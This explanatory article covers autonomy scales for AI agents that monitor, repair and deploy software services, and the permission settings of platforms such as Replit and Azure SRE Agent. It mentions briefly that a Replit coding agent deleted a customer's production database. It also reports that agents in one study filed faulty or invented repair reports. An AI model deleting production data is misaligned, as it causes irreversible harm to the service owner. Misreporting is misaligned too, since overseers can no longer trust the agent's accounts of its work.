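# Levels of autonomy in AI agents that build, operate and maintain software and web services

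## How an AI agent runs a software service

AI agents that build, operate and maintain software are language models that use tools in a loop to pursue a goal. The tools let them read logs, edit code, run commands and, where their owners allow it, put a new version of a program online. An agent's autonomy is how much it does without a person's involvement. This ranges from answering an engineer's question about a fault, with the engineer doing the rest, to noticing the fault, repairing it and publishing the repair on its own. Most of the agents' work begins only after a program has launched.

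### What happens to a service after launch

A web service, such as an online shop, is a program that runs continuously and answers users' requests over the internet. Production is the live version that users depend on, and a deployment puts a new version into production. A developer usually submits new code as a pull request, a proposed change that colleagues can review before anyone merges it. Changes to configuration, the settings a program reads as it runs, sometimes reach production by a quicker route.

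A running service emits telemetry, which OpenTelemetry's *Observability primer* divides into logs (timestamped messages), metrics (numbers aggregated over time, such as the error rate) and traces (records of a single request's path through a system). Monitoring software checks these data against conditions that engineers have set and raises an alert when something needs immediate attention. Google's *Introduction* to site reliability engineering (SRE), the work of keeping production services available and fast, separates alerts from tickets, which can wait a few days.

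An incident is a fault in production that needs a response. The engineer on call usually tries mitigation first, which means restoring the service whether or not that removes the root cause (the fault that produced the symptoms). A common mitigation is a rollback, which returns the service to an earlier working version. Rollbacks suit the typical incident because changes cause most outages. Google put the share at roughly 70%, though that figure is old and comes from one company. Many faults caused by changes are regressions, in which a change breaks something that used to work. Google recommends releasing each change gradually, detecting trouble fast and rolling back safely.

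Cloudflare (2025) published a minute-by-minute record of an outage on December 5, 2025. Its engineers switched off an internal testing tool using a configuration system that spreads changes to every server within seconds, and the change exposed a bug that had been in the code for years. Websites accounting for about 28% of the web traffic Cloudflare served began returning errors. The change went out at 08:47, automated alerts followed at 08:50, engineers reverted the change at 09:11, and traffic was back to normal at 09:12. Of those 25 minutes, 21 passed between the alert and the revert, and automation might shorten that interval because, as Google puts it, "humans add latency."

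### Autonomic computing and the limits of fixed rules

The ambition to take people out of that interval is older than language models. In 2001 Paul Horn, IBM's senior vice president of research, proposed "autonomic computing", naming it after the autonomic nervous system, which regulates heart rate and body temperature without conscious effort. Kephart and Chess (2003), in *The Vision of Autonomic Computing*, worked the proposal out. Administrators would state high-level objectives and systems would manage themselves, with four aims:

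- self-configuration: components install and connect themselves according to policy;
- self-optimisation: the system keeps tuning itself for performance or cost;
- self-healing: it detects, diagnoses and repairs faults in software and hardware;
- self-protection: it defends itself against attacks and cascading failures.

Each component would have a manager program that monitors it, analyses the data, plans a response and executes the plan, using shared knowledge about the system at every step. Kephart and Chess illustrate this with an upgrade to an accounting system. Minutes after five new modules are installed, automated tests find wrong output in three of them, and the system reverts to its old version. A diagnostic program then uses log files and a map of the dependencies between modules to infer which one caused the errors, and sends a ticket to a human developer, who debugs it.

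They expected automation to first collect information, then advise, and finally act on lower-level decisions as trust grew. They also warned that self-managing systems would magnify the consequences of any mistake people made in specifying goals.

Two decades later the vision remained unrealised. *The Vision of Autonomic Computing: Can LLMs Make It a Reality?* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) attributes this partly to early systems' reliance on rules and predefined policies, which coped badly with changing environments. A rule ties a foreseen condition to a prepared response, and either can go out of date. Google's *Monitoring Distributed Systems* gives an example: if the database is slow, alert about the database; otherwise, alert about the website. Google's engineers seldom wrote rules like that because they kept rebuilding the systems the rules described. Statistical detection of unusual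 behaviour can also go wrong, because a product launch can look like a failure in the metrics, according to *AI in SRE*, a Google white paper by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues.

A language model can read log messages and write commands that nobody planned for in advance. Zhang and colleagues used this ability to reduce the older loop to two parts, a planner and an executor, in a design they tried on a demonstration shop selling socks. The planner writes the steps, often as executable commands. The executor runs them and returns the results, and the planner checks whether the goal has been met and, if not, tries again.

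The drawback of this flexibility is that such systems do not always behave the same way twice. Malesevic and Heiser, in *AI in SRE*, a shorter overview of Google's programme, say that conventional automation can stay wherever it already works. Cloudflare's *Code Orange*, an account of the repairs that followed its outages, describes a system that releases configuration changes gradually, watches the health of the network and rolls back automatically. None of these steps requires a language model. The case for an agent is strongest where nobody anticipated the cause or the remedy.

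### The operating loop

A person or an AI agent running a service repeats a loop of four steps: monitor, act, verify and learn. In a hypothetical online shop, a developer edits the setting for the payment provider's address at 14:00 and mistypes it. Product pages still load, but every payment fails.

Within a couple of minutes, the share of failed checkout requests crosses a threshold, and an alert starts the agent. The alert does not explain the failures, so the agent collects the error logs, traces a few failed requests to the payment call, and compares the time of the first error with the list of recent changes. The edit at 14:00 fits the timing. Depending on the agent's level of autonomy, an engineer might do all this by hand, judge the agent's hypothesis, or hear about the incident the next morning. However, skill in diagnosis does not help if no alert fires. *Self-improving software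 is inevitable* (Tane, 2026), an essay by an engineer who has spent most of a decade building monitoring tools, argues that agents started by alerts detect only problems in what somebody had already decided to monitor.

Next, the agent acts by restoring the old address. Choosing the right action can take more than one attempt. *How Google SREs Use Gemini CLI to Solve Real-World Outages* (Carlesso and Medrano Llamas, 2026) describes a simulated incident in which the agent recommends a restart, the engineer approves it, and the restart fails. The agent then finds that neighbouring jobs are healthy, which suggests that the fault is in the service's own code or settings. It traces the fault to a recent configuration change and writes a correction for the engineer to review.

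Papapanagiotou and colleagues warn that rolling the whole service back to an earlier version may also remove bug fixes and security patches if dozens of changes have followed the bad one. The shop's agent therefore reverts only the one setting. An engineer might type the command, approve a command the agent has prepared, or just receive a notice that the agent has run it. Requiring approval guards against a wrong diagnosis, but the shop can't take payments while the request waits for an engineer to read it.

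The next step is to check the repair, because a command can run without error and still fix nothing. According to Papapanagiotou and colleagues, one of Google's agents waits for a set period after acting and starts a new investigation if the alert has not cleared. A cleared alert is fairly weak evidence by itself. A server can return a success code along with the wrong content, and Google notes that only an end-to-end test will catch this. If a bad repair removed the "pay" button, failed payments would fall to zero, but so would sales. The shop's agent therefore places a test order and watches until completed orders return to their usual rate. A person could run these checks, review the agent's results or accept them without looking. It helps to define success beforehand. Cloudflare requires every team that owns a service to define the metrics that distinguish a good deployment from a bad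 one, and the steps to take if a deployment goes wrong.

Learning is the step most easily skipped once the service is taking orders again. The agent writes up the incident and adds a rule that a test must confirm a new payment address responds before it goes live. The model need not change, because later runs can consult the recorded lesson. Malesevic and Heiser report that Google has a system that extracts lessons from past incidents and supplies them to agents during new ones.

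Cloudflare divides the work differently. Its engineers write short rules, and AI reviewers check every proposed code change against them. A change that appears to break a rule needs an extra manual review. The company believes the rules would have caught the changes that caused its two outages of late 2025 before release. That is plausible for coding errors it has since identified, but the rules are untested against unfamiliar ones. An agent that writes its own rules saves engineers time, but a mistaken rule will misdirect every later run until somebody notices it.

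### Technical and business outcomes

The checkout failure is an easy case in one respect, because the technical fault and the commercial damage occur together. Technical outcomes are properties of the service, such as uptime, errors and speed, while business outcomes are what the owner wants the service for, such as sign-ups, sales and satisfied users. A service can do well on one and badly on the other. OpenTelemetry gives the example of a shop that is up 100% of the time but does not always put the black shoes in the cart when a customer clicks on them. Setting the technical target also requires a commercial judgement. A goal of 99.99% availability allows about 53 minutes of downtime a year, and Google treats the choice of that number as a product question that depends on what users will accept and what alternatives they have.

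Business outcomes respond more slowly, and it is harder to trace them to a particular change. Suppose the shop has 10,000 visitors a day, of whom 3% buy, which makes about 12 orders an hour. If checkout breaks, an hour without a single order is strong evidence, since chance alone would produce it about four times in a million. Now suppose the agent redesigns the page and raises the share of buyers from 3.0% to 3.1%. Sales also move with the season, prices, advertising and whatever else the shop changed that week, so a before-and-after comparison proves little. The usual remedy is to show the old and new pages to randomly chosen groups. A common rule of thumb for the number of visitors each group needs is

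n ≈ 16p(1 − p)/d²

where p is the share who buy and d is the difference to detect. With p = 0.03 and d = 0.001, each group needs about 466,000 visitors, and the shop would wait three months for an answer. Other outcomes are slower still: a disappointed subscriber may not cancel until the next renewal.

Tane wants agents to run this longer loop as well, and argues that people should stop choosing what gets fixed next. Agents would read customer cancellations, revenue and support tickets alongside error logs, then decide what to change. For a small company, having too few customers to measure is a bigger limit than reading speed, and agents don't change that by reading more tickets than a product manager can.

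### Capability, permission and autonomy

Capability is what an agent can do successfully, whether or not anyone allows it. Permission is what the people in charge allow it to do without asking. An agent can have one without the other. It may correctly diagnose the shop's payment fault but lack the credentials to roll back the setting in production. A careless owner may also give full credentials to an agent that only guesses at the cause.

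An agent's permissions can also vary while its capability stays the same. Papapanagiotou and colleagues write that one of Google's agents handles minor incidents alone but needs a person's approval for critical operations. The agent never changes production directly. A separate control program checks each request and sends it to an engineer if the risk looks high at that moment. For example, diverting traffic away from a group of servers may be harmless on a quiet night but dangerous when traffic in the region peaks. On Google's scale of autonomy, agents likewise take over investigating faults first, then executing changes, and then approving them.

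Autonomy is partly a choice. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) treats it as something designers can set independently of capability. The paper also raises the problem of how to keep approvals meaningful when a user's only role is to approve the agent's actions. An engineer who accepts every rollback the agent prepares without reading it is only nominally involved. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of criteria and benchmarks, finds that most evaluations of autonomy rely on measures of capability, and concludes that they should also measure how much involvement an agent requires from its user. A high score on a repair test is evidence that an agent can fix an online shop's checkout page, but it doesn't show whether the shop's owner lets the agent try, or how often the agent succeeds once real orders depend on it.

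## Scales of autonomy and what they measure

Researchers and companies have proposed many scales that express an agent's autonomy as a level, usually a number from 0 to 5. Some scales rank agents by the tasks they can complete, some by the role the user plays, and others by the actions the owner allows. The same agent can therefore be at level 5 on one scale and level 3 on another, even when everyone agrees on what it does.

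### Driving automation as the model

Many of the scales follow J3016, a standard from the engineering body SAE International that sorts driving automation into six levels. At level 0 the driver does everything. At level 2 the car can steer and control its speed, but the driver has to watch the road. From level 3 the system watches the road, and at level 3 the driver must take over when prompted. A level 4 system does not need the driver to take over within set conditions, such as a mapped district, and a level 5 system can drive wherever a person could. Sheridan and Verplank had already drawn up a ten-level scale of automation for undersea vehicles in 1978, but *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) cites J3016 as the scale that became a basis for regulation and industry practice.

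*Data Agents* (2026) applies the six levels, with much the same names, to agents that manage and analyse data. Its level 4 agent monitors a company's data systems unsupervised and finds problems that nobody has pointed out. Its level 5 agent invents new methods, which has no equivalent in driving, where a level 5 car only has to be able to drive everywhere. A scale by Mirsky (2025), summarised in *Agents of Chaos* (2026), stays closer to the handover between car and driver. At Mirsky's level 2, an agent carries out well-defined subtasks alone. At level 3, it must also recognise when a situation exceeds its competence and pass control to a person; getting stuck and waiting does not count.

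Driving is one continuous task with one set of controls, while running a web service consists of separate jobs. An owner can give an agent one of these jobs in the morning and take it back in the afternoon by changing the agent's credentials. J3016 levels cannot easily reflect such decisions because they describe a driving system as its manufacturer designed it.

### The role left to the user

Feng, McDonald and Zhang put the decision at the centre of *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*. They rank agents by what remains for the user to do. Their running example keeps the model, the tools, the computer and the request the same (a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States) and changes only the user's role:

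- Level 1, operator: the user plans the work and makes the decisions. The agent helps when called on, for instance by suggesting search terms or completing a line of code.
- Level 2, collaborator: user and agent plan together and divide the tasks. The user can edit the agent's work or take it over at any moment.
- Level 3, consultant: the agent plans and does most of the work, and asks the user for expertise and preferences. The user can pause it and request changes, but may have no means of taking over directly.
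- Level 4, approver: the agent turns to the user only when it is stuck, lacks a password or is about to do something consequential. The user can specify beforehand which actions need approval.
- Level 5, observer: the agent makes every decision. The user can read its activity log and press an emergency off switch.

Levels 3 and 4 are the hardest to tell apart. Before writing up its findings, a level 3 agent might ask what the user wants from the report, while a level 4 agent might pick a format and ask the user to approve it. During an incident, a level 3 agent would ask the engineer which of two remedies suits the service, while a level 4 agent would prepare a rollback and ask for confirmation.

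Only the user's role changes in Feng and colleagues' running example, which supports their view that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. They also separate autonomy from agency, the capacity to carry out intentional actions, which depends largely on an agent's tools. An agent that can only use a calculator but runs all day without supervision has little agency and a lot of autonomy.

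Autonomy can be set independently of capability, but mainly in one direction. A developer can always restrict a capable agent, but a weak agent given a hard job and a high level of autonomy will fail unattended. Capability therefore limits which levels are worth choosing, and Feng and colleagues accept that it can influence autonomy. They also don't treat a higher level as a better one. They think the risks of level 5 may outweigh its benefits in most cases, and see the best case for it in closed test environments and in work where people's interventions make the result worse.

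Their definition of "user" includes other AI agents, so a level 4 agent may send its requests for approval to a program. This is awkward for anyone responsible for a live service, because an online shop run this way has no person in the loop even though its agent is below the top level of the scale.

To measure autonomy, the paper proposes "assisted evaluation". Testers set a pass mark and first let the agent attempt the tasks without help. If it reaches the mark, they rate it level 5. If it does not, they allow approvals and rejections, then consultation, and so on down until it succeeds, and they set its level by the help it needed. This is useful, but a low result could reflect a lack of either permission or ability. An agent that could repair a checkout page but must wait for approval would fail the unassisted round, and so would an agent that does not know how to repair it. It might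 be possible to distinguish the two from the testers' notes, but not from the level alone.

### Levels written for service maintenance

Zhang and colleagues rank tasks instead in *The Vision of Autonomic Computing* (2024), which tested language models on the old goal of autonomic computing. Their scale is one of the few written for keeping a service running. At levels 1 and 2 the agent carries out instructions, and from level 3 it works towards a stated goal for the health of the service. The table shows how one agent, running on OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, performed at each level.

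| Level | What the agent must do | Example | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Follow a simple step | Scale a component to three copies | 21 of 21 (100%) |
| 2 | Automate a set task | Bring response times below 300 milliseconds | 13 of 15 (87%) |
| 3 | Detect issues | Judge whether the service meets its targets | 20 of 27 (74%) |
| 4 | Find the root cause | Identify the fault behind the symptoms | 6 of 12 (50%) |
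| 5 | Maintain the service fully | Carry out a repair that works | 3 of 12 (25%) |

The agent looked after the product catalogue of Sock Shop, the demonstration shop. The researchers ran each task three times, and two of them graded the results by reading the agent's transcripts. For levels 3 to 5, they disrupted the catalogue by replacing its software with a version that did not work, using up all its processing power, or gradually raising the traffic. The agent had targets, such as keeping processor and memory use under half of what was available. In each of the nine trials, it made three consecutive attempts to check the service and, if necessary, repair it.

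Zhang and colleagues concluded from these results that the agent could achieve "Level 3 autonomy". However, they did not say what success rate a level requires, and the agent's level depends on that threshold. It reached level 1 if the threshold is 90%, level 2 if it is 80%, level 3 if it is 70%, and level 4 if it is 50%.

The sample is also small. If the 27 checks were independent, a 95% confidence interval for the detection rate would run from about 55% to 87%. They were not independent, because three came from each of nine trials, so the real uncertainty is probably larger. For full repair, at 3 out of 12, the interval would run from 9% to 53% even assuming independence.

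The level's full name is "Proactive Issue Detection", but the agent earned its 74% without having to notice trouble unprompted, because the researchers injected the fault and then told it to check. The agent also passed if it correctly reported that nothing was wrong, and in one trial it got three out of three after the attempt to cause trouble had failed. The prompt contained details specific to Sock Shop, such as the right label for finding the catalogue, because the agent otherwise wasted steps on wrong guesses. The test therefore showed that a model from 2023 could often tell, when asked, whether one small service was meeting its targets, which is less than the scale's definition of level 3 requires. The result is also dated, because agents now use models that are several generations newer.

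A second experiment from the same study casts doubt on the order of the levels. Here a manager agent divided the work among agents that each ran one component. This arrangement passed 7 of 12 tasks at level 2 and 9 of 10 at level 3, which is supposed to be harder. In two of the three trials with the broken catalogue software, the agents repaired the fault without identifying the cause, which amounts to passing level 5 while failing level 4. On-call engineers do the same when they roll back first and investigate later. Finding causes and restoring service are separate skills rather than successive stages.

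The scale also has no level for checking a repair or for learning from an incident. Checking matters because 4 of the 18 reasons the researchers tallied for failed repairs were faulty reports, including invented ones.

### Capability and permission on separate scales

Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, object that scales modelled on J3016 often fold technical ability and permission into a single progression. Their employer, the oil company ExxonMobil, uses two. Capability levels C1 to C5 run from a model that returns a result when called, through junior and senior "operators", to a system that could run an entire operation. Permission levels A1 to A5 describe what people still do:

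- A1: people carry out the work and call on the agent for single tasks.
- A2: the agent advises, and people do everything that has an effect.
- A3: the agent acts under supervision.
- A4: people set goals and limits in advance and no longer approve individual steps.
- A5: people set policy and delegate the decisions.

Reviewers first assess the capability level, which caps the permission level. They then ask whether the risk is acceptable at that cap and, if not, lower the permission level until it is. If the risk is unacceptable even at A1, the application needs a redesign.

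One of the company's own systems finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. A supervising agent sends each request to specialised agents that locate the gap, find its cause in the logs, and start a job to refill it. Each specialist alone is at C3, but together they pursue a goal through several steps, so the reviewers rated the whole system C4. They deployed it at A3 because a badly judged refill can corrupt other data that depend on it. A second system answers engineers' questions about oil wells. It is capable of C3 work but only gives advice (A2), because wrongly sized equipment is hard to remove once it is installed underground.

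These cases show that the two scales can record a deliberate restriction, but the paper gives no error rates or incident counts, so the cases don't show whether the restrictions were right. A3 is also broad, covering both an agent whose every action a person approves and an agent that acts without approval as long as people can reverse the action or limit the damage. These two arrangements place very different demands on an engineer on call. Part of the case for A3 was that repairs to the drilling data are reversible, yet the same assessment lists silent errors spreading downstream as a risk. Restoring the data would not reverse decisions that people had already based on the faulty data.

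*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) treats that point more clearly by putting the user's role on one axis, with five levels adapted from Feng, McDonald and Zhang, and the agent's operational reach on another. Reversibility belongs to the second axis because it depends on what an action does and how hard it is to undo; a deleted database is just as hard to recover when an engineer approved the deletion.

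Other scales rank only what an agent is permitted to do. *Designing Intelligent Enterprise Agents* (deVadoss, 2026) proposes five levels for company software: observe, draft, prepare an action for approval, execute low-risk or reversible actions, and execute high-impact actions. This scale is easy to apply because an owner can work out most of an agent's level from its credentials, but it doesn't measure how well the agent performs. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing robots, ties permission to where a machine works and whom its mistakes would affect, so a robot allowed to operate alone in a warehouse is not automatically allowed to do so in a care home.

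### Evidence for raising and lowering a level

Once permission is a separate decision, there must be grounds for changing it. Several of the 2026 proposals use evidence gates, which are conditions that an agent must meet to receive a level and keep meeting to retain it. *Soei* (Khan and Kumar K S, 2026) defines such gates for coding agents. Its levels run from suggesting code (L0), through editing files with approval (L1) and editing without step-by-step approval (L2), to several agents building on one another's work (L3) and merging and deploying within a policy (L4). L2 requires every claim that a task is finished to be either independently checked or flagged as not independently checked. L4 also requires a signed record of where each piece of software came from, and the agent loses the level automatically if its results deteriorate, for example after a change of model.

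Khan and Kumar K S propose these gates but have not tried using them to grant levels. Their measurements suggest that the upper levels are far off. In 45 working sessions from one developer, a check had been run for only 42% of the to-dos that the agent marked complete after an edit, while the target for L3 is 95%. Even 42% is generous, because the prototype records that a check ran but not whether it passed.

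Weber and Taneja (2026), in *The Digital Apprentice*, give the most exact rule for promotion, and apply it to each skill separately. Take a window W of consecutive outputs and count how many a person had to correct. The correction rate is

ρ(W) = corrected outputs / all outputs in W

An agent becomes eligible for the next level when its correction rate is below a fixed threshold and lower than it was three windows earlier. For example, if each window holds 50 outputs and the threshold is 5%, an agent that needed ten corrections three windows ago and needs two now has gone from 20% to 4% and meets both conditions. If a validated quality score exists, enough outputs must also meet the required score. A person must then authorise the promotion, but demotion is automatic.

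Read literally, the rule excludes an agent that needed no corrections in either window, because zero is not lower than zero. A small change would fix that. More seriously, as Weber and Taneja themselves point out, few corrections may mean either that the agent is good or that the reviewer has stopped reading. They recommend occasionally planting errors to see whether the reviewer catches them. *Making Agents More Consistent* (2026) proposes measuring reviewers directly, by how long they take to decide, how often they open the evidence and how often they reject anything. If reviewers approve within seconds, do not open the evidence and reject nothing for a quarter, the system stops granting that capability permission to run unattended.

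Demotion has the same problem. At the top level in *The Digital Apprentice*, a person steps in only for exceptions, so corrections become rare whatever the quality of the work. Demotion at that level therefore has to rely more on a second trigger, the agent's uncertainty on unfamiliar inputs. The paper's small experiment used another model to score the quality of written output and did not test the promotion rule.

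Any gate of this kind has other limits. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) points out that evidence of competence in analysis is not evidence of competence in acting alone, and that results from a test environment carry over to production only under stated conditions. A hundred correct diagnoses would therefore not entitle an agent to make the repairs. Rare disasters are even harder to rule out. If an agent has made 100 deployments without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as 3% at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below one in a thousand requires about 3,000 clean deployments, which could take a small shop years.

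*Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) argues against letting a good record raise the limit and proposes a fixed ceiling for each task. Below the ceiling, an agent's record can support decisions about its reliability, but a claim about security also needs outside evidence, such as an independent audit or a test that the agent cannot run on itself. The ceiling guards against an agent gradually acquiring powers that nobody would have granted it at the start. The drawback is that somebody must choose the ceiling before much evidence exists.

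The autonomy certificates that Feng and colleagues propose also set a maximum level. A developer would submit an agent to an outside body with an "autonomy case" arguing that it behaves at a given level and no higher. The body would run its own tests and certify the agent with a specific model, prompts and tools in a specific environment. A new tool or a different environment would invalidate the certificate, though renewal could be quick after minor changes. On a web service, the environment changes with every deployment, so the certifier would have to decide which changes invalidate the certificate. Because the certificate only limits autonomy, a buyer could rely on it as evidence that the agent asks before acting, but not that the actions it proposes are sensible.

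### One bug-fixing agent on three scales

A hypothetical online shop uses an agent that watches its error logs, traces each bug to its cause, writes a fix, runs the tests and opens a pull request. On a copy of the shop, the agent has reliably found and repaired a wide range of injected faults. In the first arrangement, an engineer reviews and deploys each fix. In the second, the agent deploys every fix that passes the tests without asking anyone, but the engineers can read its log and switch it off. The table rates both arrangements on the scales of Feng, McDonald and Zhang (the user's role), Zhang and colleagues (maintenance tasks) and ExxonMobil (capability and permission).

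| What the scale ranks | Engineer deploys | Agent deploys |
|---|---|---|
| The user's role | 4 (approver) | 5 (observer) |
| Maintenance tasks the agent can complete | 5 | 5 |
| Capability and permission, separately | C4, A3 | C4, A4 |

The agent's skill is the same in both columns, and its rating changes only on the two scales that take account of permission. Its rating on the task scale would be different if the testers looked only at production, where an agent without the right to deploy completes no repairs and might rate only level 4.

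If the agent in the second arrangement had to ask before changing the payment code, the engineer would become an approver again and the agent would return to level 4 on the first scale. Almost all its fixes would still go live without anyone reading them, so level 4 would cover both an arrangement where the engineer approves every deployment and one where the engineer sees perhaps one in fifty.

On the coding scale in *Soei*, the right to deploy would move the agent's work from L2 to L4. An owner can grant that right in a minute, and the agent will then be doing L4 work without the evidence that L4 requires.

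### A single level or a profile of the four steps

A single rating may not show how much an agent's abilities vary. The bug-fixing agent is strong at finding causes, but its rating doesn't measure whether it checks that customers can pay again after a fix, or whether it will repeat the same mistake next month. An owner who reads "level 5" and stops watching is also relying on the agent to check its fixes and avoid repeating mistakes.

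*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) ran into this problem when it rated 30 widely used products on the user-role scale, and it often had to give a range instead of a single level. ChatGPT Agent spans levels 2 to 4. HubSpot's Breeze agents are at levels 1 to 3 while a customer is designing them, and at level 5 once deployed with automatic triggers. The ratings are based on public documentation, not on tests of how the products behave.

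A profile would record each of the four steps of the operating loop separately, with permission and evidence side by side. For the shop's agent in the first arrangement, it might look like this (the test results are invented):

| Step | What it may do without asking | Evidence that it can |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor | Read all logs, at any hour | Noticed 18 of 20 injected faults unprompted |
| Act | Prepare a fix, but not deploy it | Repaired 15 of the 18 on a copy of the shop |
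| Verify | Place test orders | Caught 3 of 6 deliberately faulty fixes |
| Learn | Suggest new rules for an engineer to accept | None |

An owner can see from this that giving the agent deployment rights would be premature. The agent writes good fixes but fails to detect half of the bad ones, and an engineer's review currently makes up for that.

The argument for levels is that regulators and buyers need something simpler than a profile. A law has to set a threshold, and a buyer comparing twenty products will not study twenty tables. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* adopts the user-role levels partly for this reason. It uses them to measure an agent's freedom when assessing its risk, and requires stricter controls as the level rises. Zheng and colleagues add, from experience of corporate reviews, that people apply a complicated framework inconsistently or ignore it. A profile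 also gives vendors more room to choose flattering tests. No study has yet compared how well the two approaches predict problems in production.

People do need labels, but the right label depends on its use. A regulator worried about harm should look at the most consequential thing an agent may do without asking, even if it does everything else badly. A buyer who wants to leave a service unattended should look at the weakest of the four steps, because a loop that fails at any of them needs a person. The shop's agent would get a reassuring label from the regulator, since it cannot deploy, and a poor one from the buyer, since it has no record of learning. A simple rule can produce either label from the profile, but nobody can work out the profile from "level 4".

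## What commercial platforms let their agents do

Product documentation is good evidence of what a vendor allows its agents to do, but weak evidence of how well they do it. The settings page shows whether an owner can switch on automatic deployment. A promise that the agent "validates" each repair is less useful unless the vendor explains what validation involves and how often validated repairs fail. Documentation can therefore provide much of the information about permissions in an agent's profile, but most of the evidence about performance has to come from elsewhere. Default settings are particularly important because they determine what an agent may do for every owner who never changes them.

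### Platforms that build and host applications

Replit hosts applications that its customers build, often by describing them to an AI agent. Cortright (2026) points out in *Replit Monitoring Agent* that most of these customers have no engineer on call. The person who has to repair the app is also building it, answering their own customers and trying to grow the business.

In the spring, Replit (2026) offered app owners a button for asking its agent to investigate downtime. App monitoring showed when an app had been down, but the agent investigated only if the owner clicked the button. It then collected data from the affected period, read the logs and the code, and proposed a fix.

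Monitoring Agent, which Replit launched on October 22, 2026, starts by itself. It works in five steps:

1. Automatic checks watch three signals, which Replit lists as application error logs, HTTP errors (failed responses to visitors) and request latency (how long visitors wait).
2. If the owner has turned on alerts and automatic fixes, an alert starts the agent, which reads the production logs and metrics to find the cause.
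3. The agent writes a fix and validates it.
4. If the owner has also turned on auto-publish, the agent deploys the fix to production. Otherwise, publishing is left to the owner.
5. The agent emails the owner a summary.

Turning on auto-publish changes the owner from an approver to an observer on Feng, McDonald and Zhang's scale. How much protection this removes depends on how well the owner can review changes. An engineer who reads a change might notice that it also alters how refunds work. Someone who built the app by conversation may only be able to check that it still opens, in which case their approval adds delay but little safety.

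Validation therefore matters more on a platform like this than in a company with its own engineers. Cortright does not explain how the agent does it. The agent could repeat the request that failed, run the app's tests if there are any, or have a model reread the code, and these methods would catch very different mistakes. The alerts table provides further evidence after deployment, because an alert moves from "active" to "resolved" once the problem stops affecting the app. But the alerts cover the same three signals, and one can clear even if the app still doesn't work properly.

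The three signals also limit what starts the agent, since Replit notes that the automatic checks don't cover every metric the agent can investigate. Processor and memory use, for example, appear on charts for the owner, so a slow memory leak might not raise an alert until it slows the site for visitors or causes errors.

Replit keeps deployment logs and lists resolved alerts for 30 days, so when a fault returns every quarter, both records of its previous occurrence are already gone. A separate feature, Memories, carries context across chats and projects, but Replit presents it as a general aid, not as a record of incidents. Publishing the previous version doesn't undo every mistake either, because it doesn't restore lost data, and in 2025 a Replit coding agent deleted a customer's production database.

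Intuned, a smaller platform that runs customers' automation projects, divides the path from alert to deployment more finely, giving the owner four switches: advanced monitoring, auto-fix, auto-merge and auto-deploy. Each switch includes the ones before it, and the owner can attach written instructions to the last three. For example, an owner could let the agent merge fixes all week and have a person deploy them on Friday.

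Intuned's agent also decides what counts as a fault. When something looks abnormal, it compares failed runs with healthy ones and reports a problem only if it confirms that something is broken. It dismisses false alarms itself, which saves the owner from reading them, but this is also a permission that is easy to overlook. If the agent wrongly dismisses a real fault, the owner may not learn of it until a customer complains.

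### Azure SRE Agent's modes and defaults

Microsoft built Azure SRE Agent for engineering teams that run services on Azure, its cloud platform. The agent uses models from Anthropic or OpenAI, according to *Getting started with Azure SRE agent and some success stories* (msandbu, 2026). It receives alerts from Azure's monitoring system or an outside incident service such as PagerDuty. Microsoft explains that without such a connection, the agent investigates only when somebody asks it a question.

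Microsoft lets its agent run any command that an engineer could run with Azure's command-line tool, which covers servers, storage, networks and databases. The main exception is fixing code. For a fault in a program, the agent opens an issue on the code-hosting site GitHub, and GitHub's coding agent, Copilot, proposes a patch.

Two controls narrow this range. What Microsoft calls "permissions" determine which resources the agent's account can reach. The "run mode" determines whether the agent must ask before changing them:

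- In Review mode, the agent investigates, proposes an action and waits for an administrator to approve or deny it.
- In Autonomous mode, it acts at once and reports what it did.

An agent in Autonomous mode still has to ask a person for temporary access to resources its account cannot reach. How much an agent can do on its own therefore depends on its account's access as well as its mode.

Even in Review mode, the agent asks for approval only for operations on Azure's infrastructure. Unless the owner adds further controls, it can send emails, post to Microsoft Teams and query outside data sources without approval. During an outage, it would need approval to restart a server but could email a mistaken explanation of the outage to everyone on a mailing list without it.

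The team can also create sub-agents for particular jobs. msandbu notes that each can have its own mode but all share the main agent's identity. An autonomous sub-agent might therefore be able to change far more than its job requires.

A new agent starts in Review mode, but this setting is only a fallback. Response plans, which set out how the agent handles each type of incident, default to Autonomous mode, as do scheduled tasks. Microsoft also supplies a "quickstart" response plan for teams that connect an incident system. This plan runs in Autonomous mode, covers every affected service and handles incidents in the top three of five severity levels from Azure's monitoring, or those with the top priority from PagerDuty.

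Microsoft recommends Review mode for production incidents and security alerts, and Autonomous mode for test environments and routine reports. Its *Try Azure SRE Agent with no always-on charges* (2026) advises new customers to begin with one service and one familiar problem. A team that accepts the quickstart plan and gives the agent write access would do almost the opposite, starting with its worst incidents on every service.

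These settings are also more permissive than the earlier ones. In the 2025 preview, Microsoft required approval for any action the agent took on a user's behalf, and a post that September called read-only permissions with approvals "safe by default". Descriptions from 2025 are therefore out of date on what a new response plan allows.

Microsoft suggests watching an agent's recommendations in Review mode for two to four weeks, then switching it to Autonomous for the kinds of incident where the team consistently approves them. This is a loose version of the correction-rate rule in *The Digital Apprentice*, and it fails in the same way if reviewers stop reading the recommendations. Four weeks is also a short time to judge how an agent handles serious incidents, since a given kind might not occur in that period.

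Microsoft also suggests changing a response plan's instructions or increasing its autonomy if the plan shows a low success rate or no autonomous repairs. More autonomy makes sense if there are no autonomous repairs because every action needs approval, but a low success rate is usually a reason to reduce it.

Azure SRE Agent stores root causes, remedies and the team's preferences. Microsoft's *Overview of Azure SRE Agent* predicts that investigations will become faster and more accurate within a week, and that the agent will identify risks and suggest preventive steps within a month. The overview gives no measurements to support this timetable.

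### The cost of waiting for approval

Requiring approval has a drawback that can be measured in a demonstration. In *Reactive Incident Response with Azure SRE Agent*, Samaddar (2026) deliberately caused two faults and let the agent respond in Review mode.

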